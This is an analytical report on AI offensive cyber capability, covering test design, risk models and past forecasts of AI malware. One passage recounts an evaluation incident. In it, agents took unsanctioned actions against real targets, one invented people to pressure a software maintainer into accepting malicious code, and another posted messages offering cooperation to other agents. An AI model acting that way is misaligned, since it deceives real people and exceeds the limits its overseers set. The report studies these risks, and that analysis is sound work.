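The largest omission is that attackers can choose another model. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports a test by the non-profit SaferAI in which GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cyber tasks. Even if GPT-6 Astra refused every harmful request, attackers could still use Kimi K3.1 Pro, which refused nothing in AISI's tests. Refusals by the best closed models therefore mainly limit access to abilities that open models do not yet have. To estimate attackers' access, a researcher would have to find the most capable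 model that will help attackers and then measure what they achieve with it.

### What defenders can do with the delay

The case for restricting a powerful model is that defenders can use it first. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview and gave selected defenders access through Project Glasswing. According to Fasano and colleagues, these defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before attackers had a comparable model. AISI calls the period before attackers catch up "preparation time".

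The number of vulnerabilities found only partly measures the benefit. A flaw stops being useful to attackers once somebody has written a fix and users have installed it, and the figure does not show how many of the 10,000 had reached that point. Four to seven months is long enough to update a browser but not to replace old equipment in a hospital or a power station.

Epoch AI reports that some people doubt the restriction was necessary, because GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber tests and its general release did not cause a catastrophe. However, OpenAI had been adding cyber safeguards to its models since February, so GPT-5.5's release does not show what would have happened if the same ability had been available without safeguards. The releases of GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro are a closer test of that, but both models have been public for only a few months.

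The head start also goes only to defenders who have permission. Martin reports that in June the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from using Mythos. A hospital or software company outside the United States could then be waiting for the same open-weight release as the attackers. That release will help them too, since they can run the model on their own systems without sending confidential code to anyone, but they will start searching for flaws at the same time as the attackers.

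## What does a test score say about attacks on real networks?

An attacker who has downloaded a capable model still has to get past the target network's defences. Most of the tests described so far measured AI on networks that nobody was defending, so a high score does not translate directly into a rate of successful attacks. Some researchers want more realistic tests, while others combine test scores with estimates of who would attack, how often and with what result.

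### What the tests leave out

A company's security software monitors its network for unusual activity and raises alerts, and its staff can respond by disconnecting a machine, cancelling a stolen password or blocking a connection. An intruder may lose hours of progress or all access to the network. Zero Energy, AISI's hardest range, had automated protection but no staff to respond to attacks.

If each step of an attack has an independent chance d of alerting somebody, the chance of finishing n steps unnoticed is (1 − d)^n. At 5% per step, an attacker on a 32-step range such as The Last Ones would finish unnoticed only 19% of the time, even if every step worked. At 2% per step, the figure would be 52%, so a small difference in stealth can matter as much as a large difference in hacking skill.

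Detection stops an attack only if somebody acts in time. Suppose an alert goes off two hours into an attack and the security team responds eight hours later. The team would interrupt GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy, which took 15.4 hours, but the fastest run would have finished more than four hours earlier. Speed could therefore decide whether an attack on a defended range succeeds, even though it hardly affects a model's score on an undefended one.

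Most tests also score a model only on how far it gets, so being noisy, or easy for defenders to detect, doesn't lower its score. Noise in these tests is therefore weak evidence that the model couldn't work more quietly if told to. Irregular's evasion tests give more direct evidence of whether a model can avoid detection, and GPT-6 Astra did much worse in them than in simulated network attacks.

Testers could add defences in stages. The cheapest step is to install ordinary detection software and count the alerts from each run. The count shows how visible the model was, but not how it would have responded if a defender had cut off its access. Testing that requires people or automated systems that respond during the run. Human defenders are expensive, and they improve with practice, so the last model tested would face a stronger team than the first. An automated defender is easier to keep the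 same across tests, but the result then depends on how good that defender is, so testers could report a model's success rate against several levels of defence.

Zero Energy had no real users either, which could make it harder or easier to attack than a real network. Employees reuse passwords and approve requests they should question, which gives an attacker openings that the simulated network lacked. Their ordinary work also produces activity that an intruder can hide in. But employees sometimes notice that something is wrong and report it.

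AI can also help defenders. A company could use the same models to look for weaknesses before an attack and to investigate alerts during one. As both sides adopt better models, scores on a fixed, undefended test network will rise even if the balance between attackers and defenders stays the same.

### How strong are ordinary networks?

NCSC responded to the Zero Energy results on 1 December with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) quotes its main judgements. NCSC thinks it "possible – perhaps likely" that the latest models could compromise some British company networks. It is most concerned about networks that fall short of Cyber Essentials, a government-backed certificate for basic precautions, or of its own Cyber Assessment Framework. It warns against treating the results as "proof that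 AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation today", and expects that defenders could detect such attacks.

These statements are compatible because networks differ so much. AISI built Zero Energy to follow many recommended practices, and a company that has skipped the basic ones may have a weaker network than the simulated one. If 30% of companies had such weak networks, and a model could break into 60% of those but only 2% of the rest, it would succeed against about 19% of all companies. A test would suggest a success rate of 2% or 60%, depending on whether the test network was well or badly defended.

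NCSC did not say how large the vulnerable proportion is. It presumably knows more about British networks than it publishes, but readers can't tell whether it means 2% of them or half.

Some accidents in 2026 support the view that real systems can be easier targets than a hard cyber range. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security evaluations that summer, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed login details. These accidents don't give a success rate, because we don't know how many other systems would have kept the models out.

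Planned tests on live networks are better evidence. RUSI, a British defence and security think tank, describes a Stanford study in which an AI agent outperformed most human professionals at certain kinds of penetration testing in live enterprise environments. Such tests include the clutter and mistakes of a real network, but they leave out most of the penalty for being noticed because the owner has agreed to the intrusion.

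### AISI's incident and the loss of internet access

Making tests more realistic also creates risks. AISI's *Incident Report* (August 2026) describes a test that compared a new range with an existing one, using seven models over 122 runs. AISI gave the agents open internet access, which was standard in its cyber tests at the time, so that they could download tools as a human attacker would. It also switched off the developers' misuse filters.

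Between 25 and 28 July, agents in 10 of the runs took 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press a maintainer into approving it. The maintainer refused. AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic on 28 July and stopped all the runs within about an hour. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

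Nobody had told the agents to deceive anyone. They were looking for a way to solve the range, and in some runs a faulty instruction led them to believe no permitted solution existed. AISI says the faulty instruction doesn't fully explain their behaviour, because some agents acted the same way when they had the instructions they needed. AISI also could not establish how far the agents understood that their targets were real.

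AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests. In October, AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) announced monitoring during each run, changes to test design and tighter controls on internet access. AISI could then resume most of the work. Testers must now justify giving agents internet access, and in Zero Energy the agents had none.

Testing models without internet access makes the scores harder to apply to real attackers, who can look up a manual or download a tool in the middle of an attack. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* argues that controlled internet access is sometimes essential to a realistic test for this reason. Without it, a model will probably score lower than it would in an attacker's hands. GPT-6.2 Astra solved Zero Energy every time, so the restriction can't have hidden much of its ability there. GPT-5.6 Sol's failures are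 harder to interpret, because looking something up might have helped it past the point where it got stuck.

Open access could also distort a score. One of AISI's agents left public messages that offered to cooperate with other agents on the same challenge and explained how to reuse its accounts and files. Later agents found and used this material, so runs that AISI had meant to be independent affected one another.

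This also complicates comparisons between models. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of its 43 runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of its 35. The difference would be statistically significant if each run were an independent trial. But if several of the nine runs built on what one agent had left behind, the difference is much weaker evidence that the two models differ.

AISI is building controls meant to preserve realism while limiting what agents can reach. One possibility is a stored copy of public manuals and tools, which would give an agent much of what an attacker looks up without connecting it to outside systems.

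### Why ability is only part of risk

Even a perfectly realistic test would not show how many attackers want AI's help or what they would do with it. *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (Lukošiūtė and Swanda, 2025) divides risk assessment into identifying a harmful use, estimating how often it will happen, and estimating its consequences. A capability test identifies a possible use and helps estimate its frequency, since attackers are more likely to adopt a tool that works. It does not measure the other factors that affect whether they adopt it.

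Lukošiūtė and Swanda expect attackers to adopt AI when it cuts their costs, lets them attack many targets at once, requires little expertise, or gets them past defences at least as well as their current methods do. The consequences depend on who adopts it, whether it makes new kinds of attack possible, and how many more people can attack. Most of these factors concern scalable access, though peak performance matters most for new kinds of attack.

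Lukošiūtė and Swanda's main example is phishing. The FBI's complaint centre saw no notable increase in reported phishing in 2023, even though AI can write deceptive e-mails cheaply and fluently and OpenAI had released ChatGPT in November 2022. An industry group counted a gradual rise in phishing until March 2023, then a sudden fall, which it attributed to the closure of a free service for registering website names. Lukošiūtė and Swanda infer that writing the e-mails was probably not what had been limiting phishers.

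They also cite Cormac Herley's argument that some scammers deliberately send implausible messages so that only the most gullible people reply. For these scammers, a test of how convincingly AI writes would measure the wrong skill.

The phishing figures are weaker evidence than they appear because they count reported attacks, so they would not show whether criminals fooled more people without sending more messages. Lukošiūtė and Swanda also acknowledge that attackers might have been slow to adopt AI.

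They then tested how well chatbots answered 100 realistic requests for technical help. The models usually complied but were only moderately accurate, and Lukošiūtė and Swanda judged the risk from this use to be moderate. None of the requests concerned getting into a network or moving between machines inside it. The test also predates agents that do the work themselves for a few dollars. These agents reduce the money, time and expertise an attacker needs, so the risk now seems higher by Lukošiūtė and Swanda's own criteria.

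### Where AI lowers an attacker's costs

In the Google DeepMind paper that distinguishes capability uplift from throughput uplift, Rodriguez and colleagues looked for the AI skills that would most change the time, expertise and money an attack takes. They analysed more than 12,000 recorded cases of AI use in cyberattacks, collected by Google's threat intelligence staff, and drew up seven typical kinds of attack, including phishing, malware and denial of service (overloading a system until it stops working). They looked for the bottlenecks in each attack chain, where an attacker needs the most of these resources, and then wrote 50 challenges to test AI at different stages.

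Suppose an attack takes an expert 100 hours, including 60 to turn a flaw into a working exploit and 5 to write a convincing e-mail. AI that writes the e-mail instantly saves 5% of the work. AI that speeds up the 60-hour stage tenfold saves 54%, leaving 46 hours of work. Only 6 of those hours are in the stage that AI sped up, so further large gains on a test of that skill alone would hardly help the attacker. Counting hours also misses the benefit to a novice who could not have completed the stage at all without AI.

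Google DeepMind concluded in 2025 that the models of the time were unlikely, by themselves, to give attackers breakthrough capabilities, but that conclusion is now too old to rely on. Its researchers also thought that tests had neglected how attackers hide and keep long-term access, although AI might be particularly useful for both. Since then, results have been strongest in finding and exploiting flaws, so hiding and keeping access may now be more of a bottleneck than they were.

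### From test scores to expected harm

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, by SaferAI and collaborators, estimates harm as well as cost. It contains nine models of different attack scenarios, each of which estimates how AI changes four quantities. In simplified form, these combine as

expected yearly harm = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × harm per success

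The following example uses invented numbers.

| | Without AI | With AI | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 100 | 150 | 1.5 times |
| Attempts per attacker each year | 10 | 20 | 2 times |
| Chance of success | 5% | 8% | 1.6 times |
| Harm per success | $200,000 | $250,000 | 1.25 times |
| Expected yearly harm | $10 million | $60 million | 6 times |

The number of attackers and the number of attempts each one makes depend mainly on access. More people attack because the tool is cheap and easy to get, and each makes more attempts because an attempt takes less time, which together triples the total number of attempts. The chance of success and the harm per success depend more on ability, and changes in these two double the expected harm of each attempt.

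The expected harm from attacks depends on the ability of the AI that attackers actually have. Suppose 150 groups have an average 8% chance of success, and the best model in the world would give any group a 40% chance. If only 2 of the groups can get that model, the average rises to 8.4%. If all 150 can get it, the average rises to 40%, and the expected harm is five times what it would be without the model.

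To estimate an attack's chance of success, the SaferAI models divide it into steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods. If an attack has five independent steps and each succeeds 80% of the time, the whole attack succeeds 33% of the time. Perfecting one step raises this to 41%, while improving every step to 90% raises it to 59%. Moderate help at every step can therefore raise the chance of success more than outstanding help at one. The exception is an attack with one very weak step. If four steps succeed 90% of the time and the fifth only 10%, raising the fifth to 50% makes the attack five times as likely to succeed.

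No experiment supplies all these numbers, so the researchers ran a Delphi study, in which experts make separate estimates, see the group's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The experts estimated how the quantities would change if a model reached given scores on two public tests, Cybench and BountyBench. The researchers also had language models play the part of experts, an easy way to get many more estimates. They combined the estimates by Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer repeatedly draws a plausible value for each quantity and calculates the result. This gives a range instead of a single figure.

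That range can be very wide. If each of the four quantities in the table could be three times too high or too low, their product could be about nine times too high or too low, assuming the errors are independent and follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. The $60 million estimate would then range from about $7 million to $540 million. If the errors all go in the same direction, perhaps because the experts share a mistaken view of AI, the product could be 81 times too high or too low.

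Shared mistakes are a particular concern with simulated experts. Ten copies of one language model learned from the same text, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement among ten people with different experience. Close agreement between simulated and human experts would not show that either group was right, since both may rely on the same published reports.

According to the nine risk models, AI makes attacks faster and more effective and lets attackers reach more targets, although the main source of uplift varied. These estimates may already be hard to update. GPT-5.5 solved almost all the Cybench challenges in Kassianik's study, so a much stronger AI model can hardly score higher. A risk model that relies on Cybench would therefore show little change, even if the danger had grown much larger.

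### When one rare capability matters more

Multiplying averages works well for attacks that happen often, but it can hide a rare disaster. The clearest case is a computer worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine. An ordinary attacker has to spend time or money on each new victim, while a worm's creator spends them mainly on developing it and needs almost none for further victims. A single group may therefore do more damage than thousands of others, and the number of people with access to the capability matters much less.

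The NotPetya attack of 2017 spread from Ukrainian accounting software to companies around the world and caused more than $10 billion in damage, according to a White House assessment.

Suppose cheap AI leads to 5,000 additional successful attacks a year, each costing its victim $50,000, for a total of $250 million. Now suppose that a more capable system, available to only a few groups, creates a 1% chance each year of a worm that does $50 billion of damage. The expected harm from the worm is $500 million a year, twice as much. It falls to $50 million if the chance is 0.1%, and the two risks are equal if the chance is 0.5%.

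A peak test can help show whether such an attack is possible, but not whether its yearly chance is 0.1% or 1%. That chance depends partly on whether anyone capable of the attack would want to carry it out. Criminals earn only a small fraction of the value of the damage they do, and a worm that spreads out of control attracts police attention without necessarily earning them more. A state or a group that wants destruction has different incentives. Uplift also matters only if AI gives the capability to someone who would use it and didn't already have it.

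### Does automation make attacks more effective?

Maschmeyer (2026), in *The AI Revolution in Cyber Conflict*, an essay for the website Lawfare, argues that AI makes attacks more efficient without necessarily making them more effective. Maschmeyer accepts that AI helps attackers, especially less capable groups, do more with less time and effort, but sees little evidence that it makes states' operations better at reliably getting in, avoiding detection and achieving the intended result.

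Maschmeyer argues that AI suits defence better than attack. AI is good at recognising patterns, which helps defenders detect intruders, but bad at the original and deceptive work attackers must do to enter unnoticed and make systems do what their owners did not intend. Its errors also add risk, so automation could make the most advanced attackers' operations worse. Large organisations have more data for AI to analyse, so Maschmeyer expects the defenders' advantage to grow with the importance of the target.

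Maschmeyer cites as an example XBOW, an AI system that in June 2025 topped the rankings on HackerOne, a website where people report security flaws. It had submitted almost 1,000 reports, but one security researcher described many of the flaws as fairly basic. Maschmeyer thinks humans were still better at finding the most valuable flaws, such as zero-days in the iPhone's operating system, and sees reported AI-assisted attacks as further evidence that AI makes attackers more efficient without making them more effective.

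Results published after the essay contradict its claims about originality. Two models found their own route through Zero Energy, and GPT-6 Astra turned unknown flaws in a hardened browser into a working attack, which is close to the kind of work Maschmeyer expected would still require humans. Maschmeyer acknowledged that a different kind of AI might overcome the limits of language models, but the Astra models are language models.

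The results also weaken the claim that automation adds too much risk of failure. Both Astra models solved Zero Energy in every completed run, and the experienced testers in Yu's trial got into the internal network far more often with AI than without it. AI improved effectiveness as well as speed, although experienced testers are not the same as a state's best hackers.

The evidence on deception is more favourable to Maschmeyer. GPT-6 Astra did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol on most of Irregular's tests, but hardly better at evasion. NCSC describes the AI tools that criminals use as noisy. In AISI's July incident, the maintainer saw through the agent's attempt to get its code accepted, and the agent's unusual traffic set off an alert. However, one failed attempt is little evidence about how often such deception would work. AISI says the margin between failure and success was narrow in several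 cases and depended on people being careful.

Efficiency can also make an attacker more effective when there are many possible targets. An automated attack that works on one company in ten is effective for a criminal who wants money from any of them, but it fails nine times out of ten for a spy who needs one particular company. Maschmeyer's distinction therefore works better for espionage than for ordinary crime, which Maschmeyer does expect to increase.

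### What defenders gain

AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence* summarises work with NCSC on how defenders can use AI to strengthen systems before an attack, detect and investigate threats, and automate the response. On investigation, Kassianik's study found that a good model could cheaply answer most questions about past intrusions.

Detecting an attack as it happens is harder, because almost all activity on a network is legitimate. Suppose a large company records a million events a day, ten of them from an intruder, and its AI classifies 99% of events correctly. The AI will probably catch all ten but raise about 10,000 false alarms. A larger network provides more data, as Maschmeyer says, but it also produces more false alarms unless accuracy improves.

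Attackers can also tolerate mistakes that defenders can't. If an attacking agent breaks something, its user may try again, but a defending agent that wrongly disconnects a hospital's computers could harm patients. Dave Chismon, an NCSC official, warned in September that defenders could not yet use AI as freely as attackers, and that AI-enabled attacks would therefore probably increase.

Maschmeyer agrees that technology alone will not protect defenders. The essay's prediction holds only if they adopt AI as attackers do and fix flaws quickly, and Maschmeyer notes that bureaucracy often slows the fixes. Martin reports that software makers did issue fixes at record rates in the months after June 2026, without a comparable rise in attacks by late September, but NCSC has since reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks. Small organisations often lack the staff to install fixes promptly, and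 Maschmeyer expects them to suffer most from AI-assisted attacks, even if AI makes large organisations safer.

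## What did past forecasts of AI malware get right and wrong?

Maschmeyer's prediction that small organisations will suffer most has no deadline, but many other predictions about AI and cyberattacks do, and several of those deadlines have passed. To check a forecast, a reader needs to know what event the forecaster predicted, by when, and how likely they thought it was. The reader also needs to know whether the forecast concerned peak performance, which one successful test can confirm, or widespread use, which requires evidence about what attackers actually do.

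### Predictions that came too early

In February 2018, 26 researchers led by Miles Brundage and Shahar Avin published *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*. They considered technology that already existed or seemed plausible within five years. They expected AI to do work that had required skilled people, so that more attackers could carry out a given attack, more often and against more targets. They also expected new kinds of attack, and attacks that were more precisely targeted and harder to trace. Most of these predictions were about widespread use, although the only publicly known offensive uses at the time were experiments by security researchers.

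The five years ended a few months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. AI could write fluent phishing e-mails by then, but the FBI's complaint centre recorded no notable rise in phishing in 2023. The attacks NCSC described in late 2026, which were fast, cheap and easy to run at scale, are much closer to what the researchers expected in 2018. They seem to have correctly predicted how AI would help attackers, but expected it too soon. But they gave no probabilities and were mostly warning about what could happen, so nobody can score their forecasts precisely.

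CCS Insight, a technology research firm, included self-learning malware in its predictions for 2021 and beyond. According to ITPro's *Should we be worried about self-learning malware?*, the firm expected such malware to leave the laboratory by 2023, to become capable of beating the best defences, and to cause a major security breach by 2024. The second prediction is about peak performance and the third is about real use, though a single breach would have fulfilled it.

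Whether the prediction came true depends on what "self-learning" means. If collecting information such as new targets or passwords counts as learning, self-learning malware existed before CCS Insight made its prediction. Martin Lee of Cisco pointed out to ITPro that the Morris worm of 1988 learned of new targets from the machines it infected. A more recent program, Olympic Destroyer, collected passwords and added them to its own code.

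CCS Insight clearly meant something more advanced, and in that sense the prediction failed. Recorded Future, a company that sells threat intelligence, reviewed publicly known cases in *AI Malware* and listed one example from 2023 and 2024. It was an early prototype that used a language model to generate code, and the company judged that its makers were almost certainly experimenting without hostile intent. A public list can miss cases, but a major breach by malware that taught itself to beat the best defences would have been hard to overlook.

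The sceptics in ITPro's article did better. Two researchers at Unit 42, the threat intelligence team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, argued that criminals had little reason to spend money training AI while phishing and other simple methods still worked. Lee expected AI to be more useful for writing convincing messages than for building malware. Both views held up well through 2024. But the Unit 42 argument depended on AI being expensive to develop, and attackers can now download a capable model that someone else has trained. Lee also thought adding AI would make malware larger and therefore easier to detect. Malware that queries a remote model avoids most of the extra code, although defenders may notice the traffic.

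The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 led many people to expect a wave of AI-written malware and newly capable criminals. They were predicting widespread use, with no agreed deadline. The security company ThreatDown concluded in *The State of Malware 2025* (2025) that the wave had not come. It wrote that criminals were using AI, but "it just doesn't make much difference". It cited an October 2024 report in which OpenAI described three hostile groups that had used ChatGPT for tasks such as researching targets and debugging malware. OpenAI judged that the groups had gained little beyond what they could get from public tools without AI.

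ThreatDown did not name anyone who had predicted the wave, so its verdict applies to a general expectation, and some forecasters may have been more careful. OpenAI was judging the effect of its own product, based on the accounts it had caught. Still, ThreatDown's explanation is convincing. Chatbots save criminals some time by searching, summarising and rewriting. But ransomware gangs, which lock up victims' data until the victims pay, were short of people to carry out attacks, and a chatbot that gives advice does not fill that shortage.

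ThreatDown expected agents to change this. It predicted that well-funded gangs could soon use them to carry out far more attacks on large organisations, and that AI could transform cybersecurity in 2025. In November 2026, NCSC reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks, but the rise had begun only that September, and NCSC did not describe it as a wave of attacks on large organisations. ThreatDown wrote only that these things "could" happen, so its forecast could not strictly be wrong. It was right that agents would matter more than chatbots, but it probably expected criminals to use them sooner than they did.

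### Telling a prototype from a working weapon

Between July and November 2025, four reports each announced some kind of first in AI malware. Recorded Future sorts AI malware into five levels of maturity to separate experiments from attacks. It counts software as AI malware only if its development or runtime behaviour depends on generative AI.

| Level | What the AI does | Recorded Future's example |
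|---|---|---|
| 1. Experimenting | powers a prototype or demonstration | PromptLock, ransomware from an academic project |
| 2. Adopting | helps with familiar work, such as writing code or phishing e-mails | a tool for controlling hacked machines that a state-sponsored group developed using Google's Gemini |
| 3. Optimizing | takes part in the attack, for example by generating commands | Lamehug, a data-stealing program linked to the Russian group APT28 |
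| 4. Transforming | plans and carries out several steps under human supervision | an espionage campaign that used Claude Code |
| 5. Scaling | runs whole campaigns without human oversight | none |

PromptLock shows why such a scale is useful. It was a demonstration for a research paper, though early reports presented it as the first AI-powered ransomware. It proved that someone could build such a program, which is evidence of plausibility, but it had no victims. Lamehug is different because Ukraine's national cyber response team found it and linked it, with moderate confidence, to a group that works for a state.

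However, the scale combines how much the AI does with whether attackers use it, and the two don't always go together. PROMPTFLUX, a program that used Gemini to rewrite its own code, is at Level 1 because Google considered it experimental, although its use of AI while running would fit Level 3. Two penetration-testing toolkits are at Level 3 because they use AI agents, but Recorded Future cites no attack that used them. Level 3 software has therefore not necessarily been used in a crime.

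The levels also do not measure how widely a tool is used. If 10,000 criminals used a Level 2 phishing tool and one spy agency used a Level 4 system, the phishing tool might do more damage. It would be clearer to score the AI's role in a tool separately from how widely the tool is used. PROMPTFLUX would then score high for the AI's role and low for use, and the phishing tool would score the opposite.

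Recorded Future placed almost all known cases at Levels 1 to 3, with one disputed case at Level 4, and found no confirmed malware that carried its own AI model and ran it on the victim's machine. It argued that other companies had exaggerated the danger, even though a threat intelligence company could profit from exaggerating it. But it also profits from appearing reliable, and the article ends by recommending its own malware service. More importantly, its cases stop in late 2025. Organisations in several sectors have since reported attacks by AI agents running on hacking toolkits, so the finding that most cases fall at the lower levels applies to an earlier period.

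### NCSC's three assessments

NCSC has published three forecasts of how AI will affect cyberattacks, in January 2024, in May 2025, and in November 2026 alongside its annual review. They are easier to check than most forecasts because NCSC uses the British intelligence profession's scale of probability terms, which gives each term a numerical range. "Unlikely" means roughly 25–35%, "realistic possibility" 40–50%, "likely" 55–75%, "highly likely" 80–90%, and "almost certain" at least 95%.

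All three are mainly about use. The latest is NCSC's *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion* (2026). O'Sullivan (2026) reports its main judgements in *National Cyber Security Centre warns of AI-powered cyberattacks on critical infrastructure*.

| | January 2024, to 2025 | May 2025, to 2027 | November 2026, to 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novices and criminals | Novices gain significantly in phishing and moderately in malware, both from a low base | Skilled criminals sell AI tools that help novices, from a low base | Criminal gangs highly likely to increase the scale and efficiency of their attacks |
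| States | Realistic possibility that the most capable gain in malware and exploits | Skilled groups highly likely to get better at finding and using zero-days | China, Russia and others highly likely to use AI routinely |
| Automation | Exploit development still relies on human experts | Fully automated advanced attacks unlikely | AI mainly speeds up and scales existing methods |

The NCSC has predicted most consistently that AI would improve existing attack methods more than it would create new ones. The evidence so far supports this. In the year to August 2026, 88% of incidents at large organisations began in one of four familiar ways, such as phishing or misuse of a genuine account (Constantin, 2026, *NCSC annual review*). AI may still have contributed to these incidents, since an attacker can use an AI agent to exploit an old flaw. But the figure counts against forecasts that AI would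 make older forms of attack obsolete.

NCSC's 2024 forecast of modest gains for novices also looks reasonable for the two years it covered. In the last months of that period, RAND ran a trial of 2025 chatbots and found that people without expert skill mostly failed the harder attack chains, with or without AI. Three months after the trial ended, an agent running on newer models solved the same challenges, so the forecast could be misleading soon after the period it covered.

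NCSC was less accurate about what would limit attackers. In 2024, it thought that training AI on high-quality data would remain crucial to using it well in cyberattacks. But the attackers in Recorded Future's only Level 4 case, whom Anthropic identified as Chinese state actors, used a commercial coding agent. NCSC was right that a state would be among the first to make advanced use of AI, though this state did not need its own model. NCSC did, however, see a realistic possibility that data, expertise and money would matter less as better models spread.

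NCSC quickly changed its view of exploit development. In January 2024, it expected limited gains, and only for groups that were already capable. By May 2025, it thought the most significant development in AI and hacking was highly likely to come from this area. That judgement has held up well. Claude Mythos Preview and its successors have been especially good at finding flaws, and software makers have been fixing flaws in record numbers. In *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026), NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, notes that the Linux project fixed more than a thousand flaws in its core software in a single month.

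NCSC's May 2025 judgement that fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks were unlikely "to 2027" is the hardest to score. Two models have since broken into the Zero Energy range without human help, at a time when NCSC still gave such attacks about a 30% chance. But the range had no security team and the models effectively started with a foothold, so they did not carry out a complete attack on a defended target. It is also unclear whether the forecast period ends at the start or end of 2027. Even if somebody carries out such an attack in time, one event with a 30% chance would not be a surprising failure, and NCSC had warned that technical surprise was likely.

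### What the forecasts for 2028 leave unclear

The newest forecasts will be hard to check too. NCSC considers it highly likely that attackers will use "AI-powered malware" in a ransomware attack on critical British infrastructure by 2028. If the term includes malware that a criminal wrote with a chatbot's help, such an attack may already have happened without anyone being able to tell that AI was involved. If it covers only malware that has to query an AI model during the attack, investigators could find evidence of it, but the forecast would be much harder to fulfil.

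Horne also warned in November of a "real prospect of an unprecedented rise" in incidents over the coming months. Later figures could be compared with those Constantin gives for the year to August 2026, when NCSC received 1,831 reports of attacks, gave support in 337 cases and classed 80 as nationally significant. However, O'Sullivan reports that a planned law would make regulated organisations report significant incidents within 24 hours. If it passes, the number of reports could rise sharply without any increase in attacks. The count of nationally significant incidents would be a better measure, because organisations are already more likely to report those.

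On 3 November, according to Martin, NCSC officials said they had not yet seen exploitation rise to match the surge in discovered flaws. On 24 November, NCSC reported a marked rise since September in AI-assisted attacks. Both statements could be true if attackers were using AI agents more often against years-old weaknesses but making little use of the flaws defenders had just found. The evidence may also have changed in those three weeks, or NCSC may have taken that long to recognise the pattern.

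The NCSC expected AI mainly to speed up existing methods. Less than a month after saying so, it called the Zero Energy results "a significant step up in cyber capability", as KBY Technologies reports. This does not contradict the forecast, which was about what attackers would do, because they may keep using simple methods for as long as those work, even when AI can do something harder.

### The AI 2027 security forecast

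*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, is a scenario in which AI progress accelerates dramatically over the following two and a half years. Its supplement on hacking, *Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025), gives figures for the best model inside a leading American company and a leading Chinese one. These are forecasts of peak performance, and the models need not be available outside the company.

| | December 2024 (estimate) | December 2025 | December 2026 | December 2027 |
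|---|---|---|---|---|
| American model, Cybench score | 40% | 80% | 100% | – |
| American model, hacking horizon | 10 minutes | 50 minutes | 5 hours | 200,000 hours |
| Chinese model, Cybench score | 35% | 50% | 90% | – |
| Chinese model, hacking horizon | 6 minutes | 12 minutes | 2 hours | 4,000 hours |

Dean's hacking horizon is a 50% time horizon measured against a top team of five instead of a single expert, so five hours represents about 25 hours of expert work. The AI must also cost no more than the team. To convert Cybench results to real hacking, Dean assumed that a comparable real task would take five times as long as a competition puzzle, because a real attacker has no guarantee that a solution exists and may follow several false trails. On this assumption, a model that could solve a 25-hour puzzle would have a horizon of five hours. If the factor were ten, the horizon would be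 two and a half hours.

The Cybench forecast was close. In the study by Kassianik and colleagues, GPT-5.5, released in spring 2026, solved 94% of the challenges for at most $2.10 per attempt. Dean's test would allow ten answers to each challenge and usually a much larger budget, so the same model would probably score higher on it. DeepSeek V4 Flash, an inexpensive Chinese model, solved 86%, close to the 90% that Dean expected from the best Chinese model by December.

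The predicted growth was also realistic. An increase from 50 minutes to five hours in a year is a doubling every 4.6 months, almost exactly the rate AISI estimated in February 2026, before newer models exceeded it. The predicted level is harder to check because nobody has timed five-person teams on the relevant tasks. The Last Ones takes one expert about 20 hours, so a team of five would need about four hours if they could divide the work perfectly. A later version of Mythos Preview completed it in six of ten attempts, and the Astra models have since solved a harder range every time. These results suggest that peak performance reached Dean's December 2026 figure on time or early, at least on networks without active defenders.

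Dean also expected China to stay about six months behind the United States until early 2027. AISI estimated the lag of leading open-weight models, most of which are Chinese, at 4 to 7 months. The comparison is imperfect because Dean described companies' internal models, while AISI tested released ones.

This success is little evidence for the late 2027 forecasts. Dean extended Cybench's existing trend to 2026, but the later figures assume that AI speeds up AI research enormously. They have the American model's horizon growing 500-fold between August and December 2027, to about a century of full-time work for the team. Some of the other estimates draw on a poll of about ten people at a security workshop, and outsiders could never check a few of them, such as a 2% slowdown in China's AI progress due to American sabotage.

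### Why the errors recur

A demonstration can show that an attack is possible long before many attackers find it worthwhile. CCS Insight expected laboratory work to lead to a major breach within about a year. How long this takes depends on whether the new method is cheaper or better than the old one, and on how easily criminals can get it.

Vague forecasts are hard to check. ThreatDown advertises its 2026 report with the line "You have six months to prepare", which sets a deadline without specifying what to prepare for. Even NCSC's 2024 forecast that AI would almost certainly increase the volume and impact of attacks is hard to check. A rise in attacks would not be enough to confirm it, because we would also need to know how many there would have been without AI.

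A forecaster who gives a probability p for a clear event can be scored with the Brier score, (p − o)², where o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50% gets 0.25. A forecaster who calls an event 85% likely scores 0.02 if it happens and 0.72 if it doesn't. One result is not enough to judge a forecaster, because out of ten events that are each 85% likely, one or two should fail to happen. Readers would need to score many of NCSC's judgements to find out whether it is too cautious or too alarmed.

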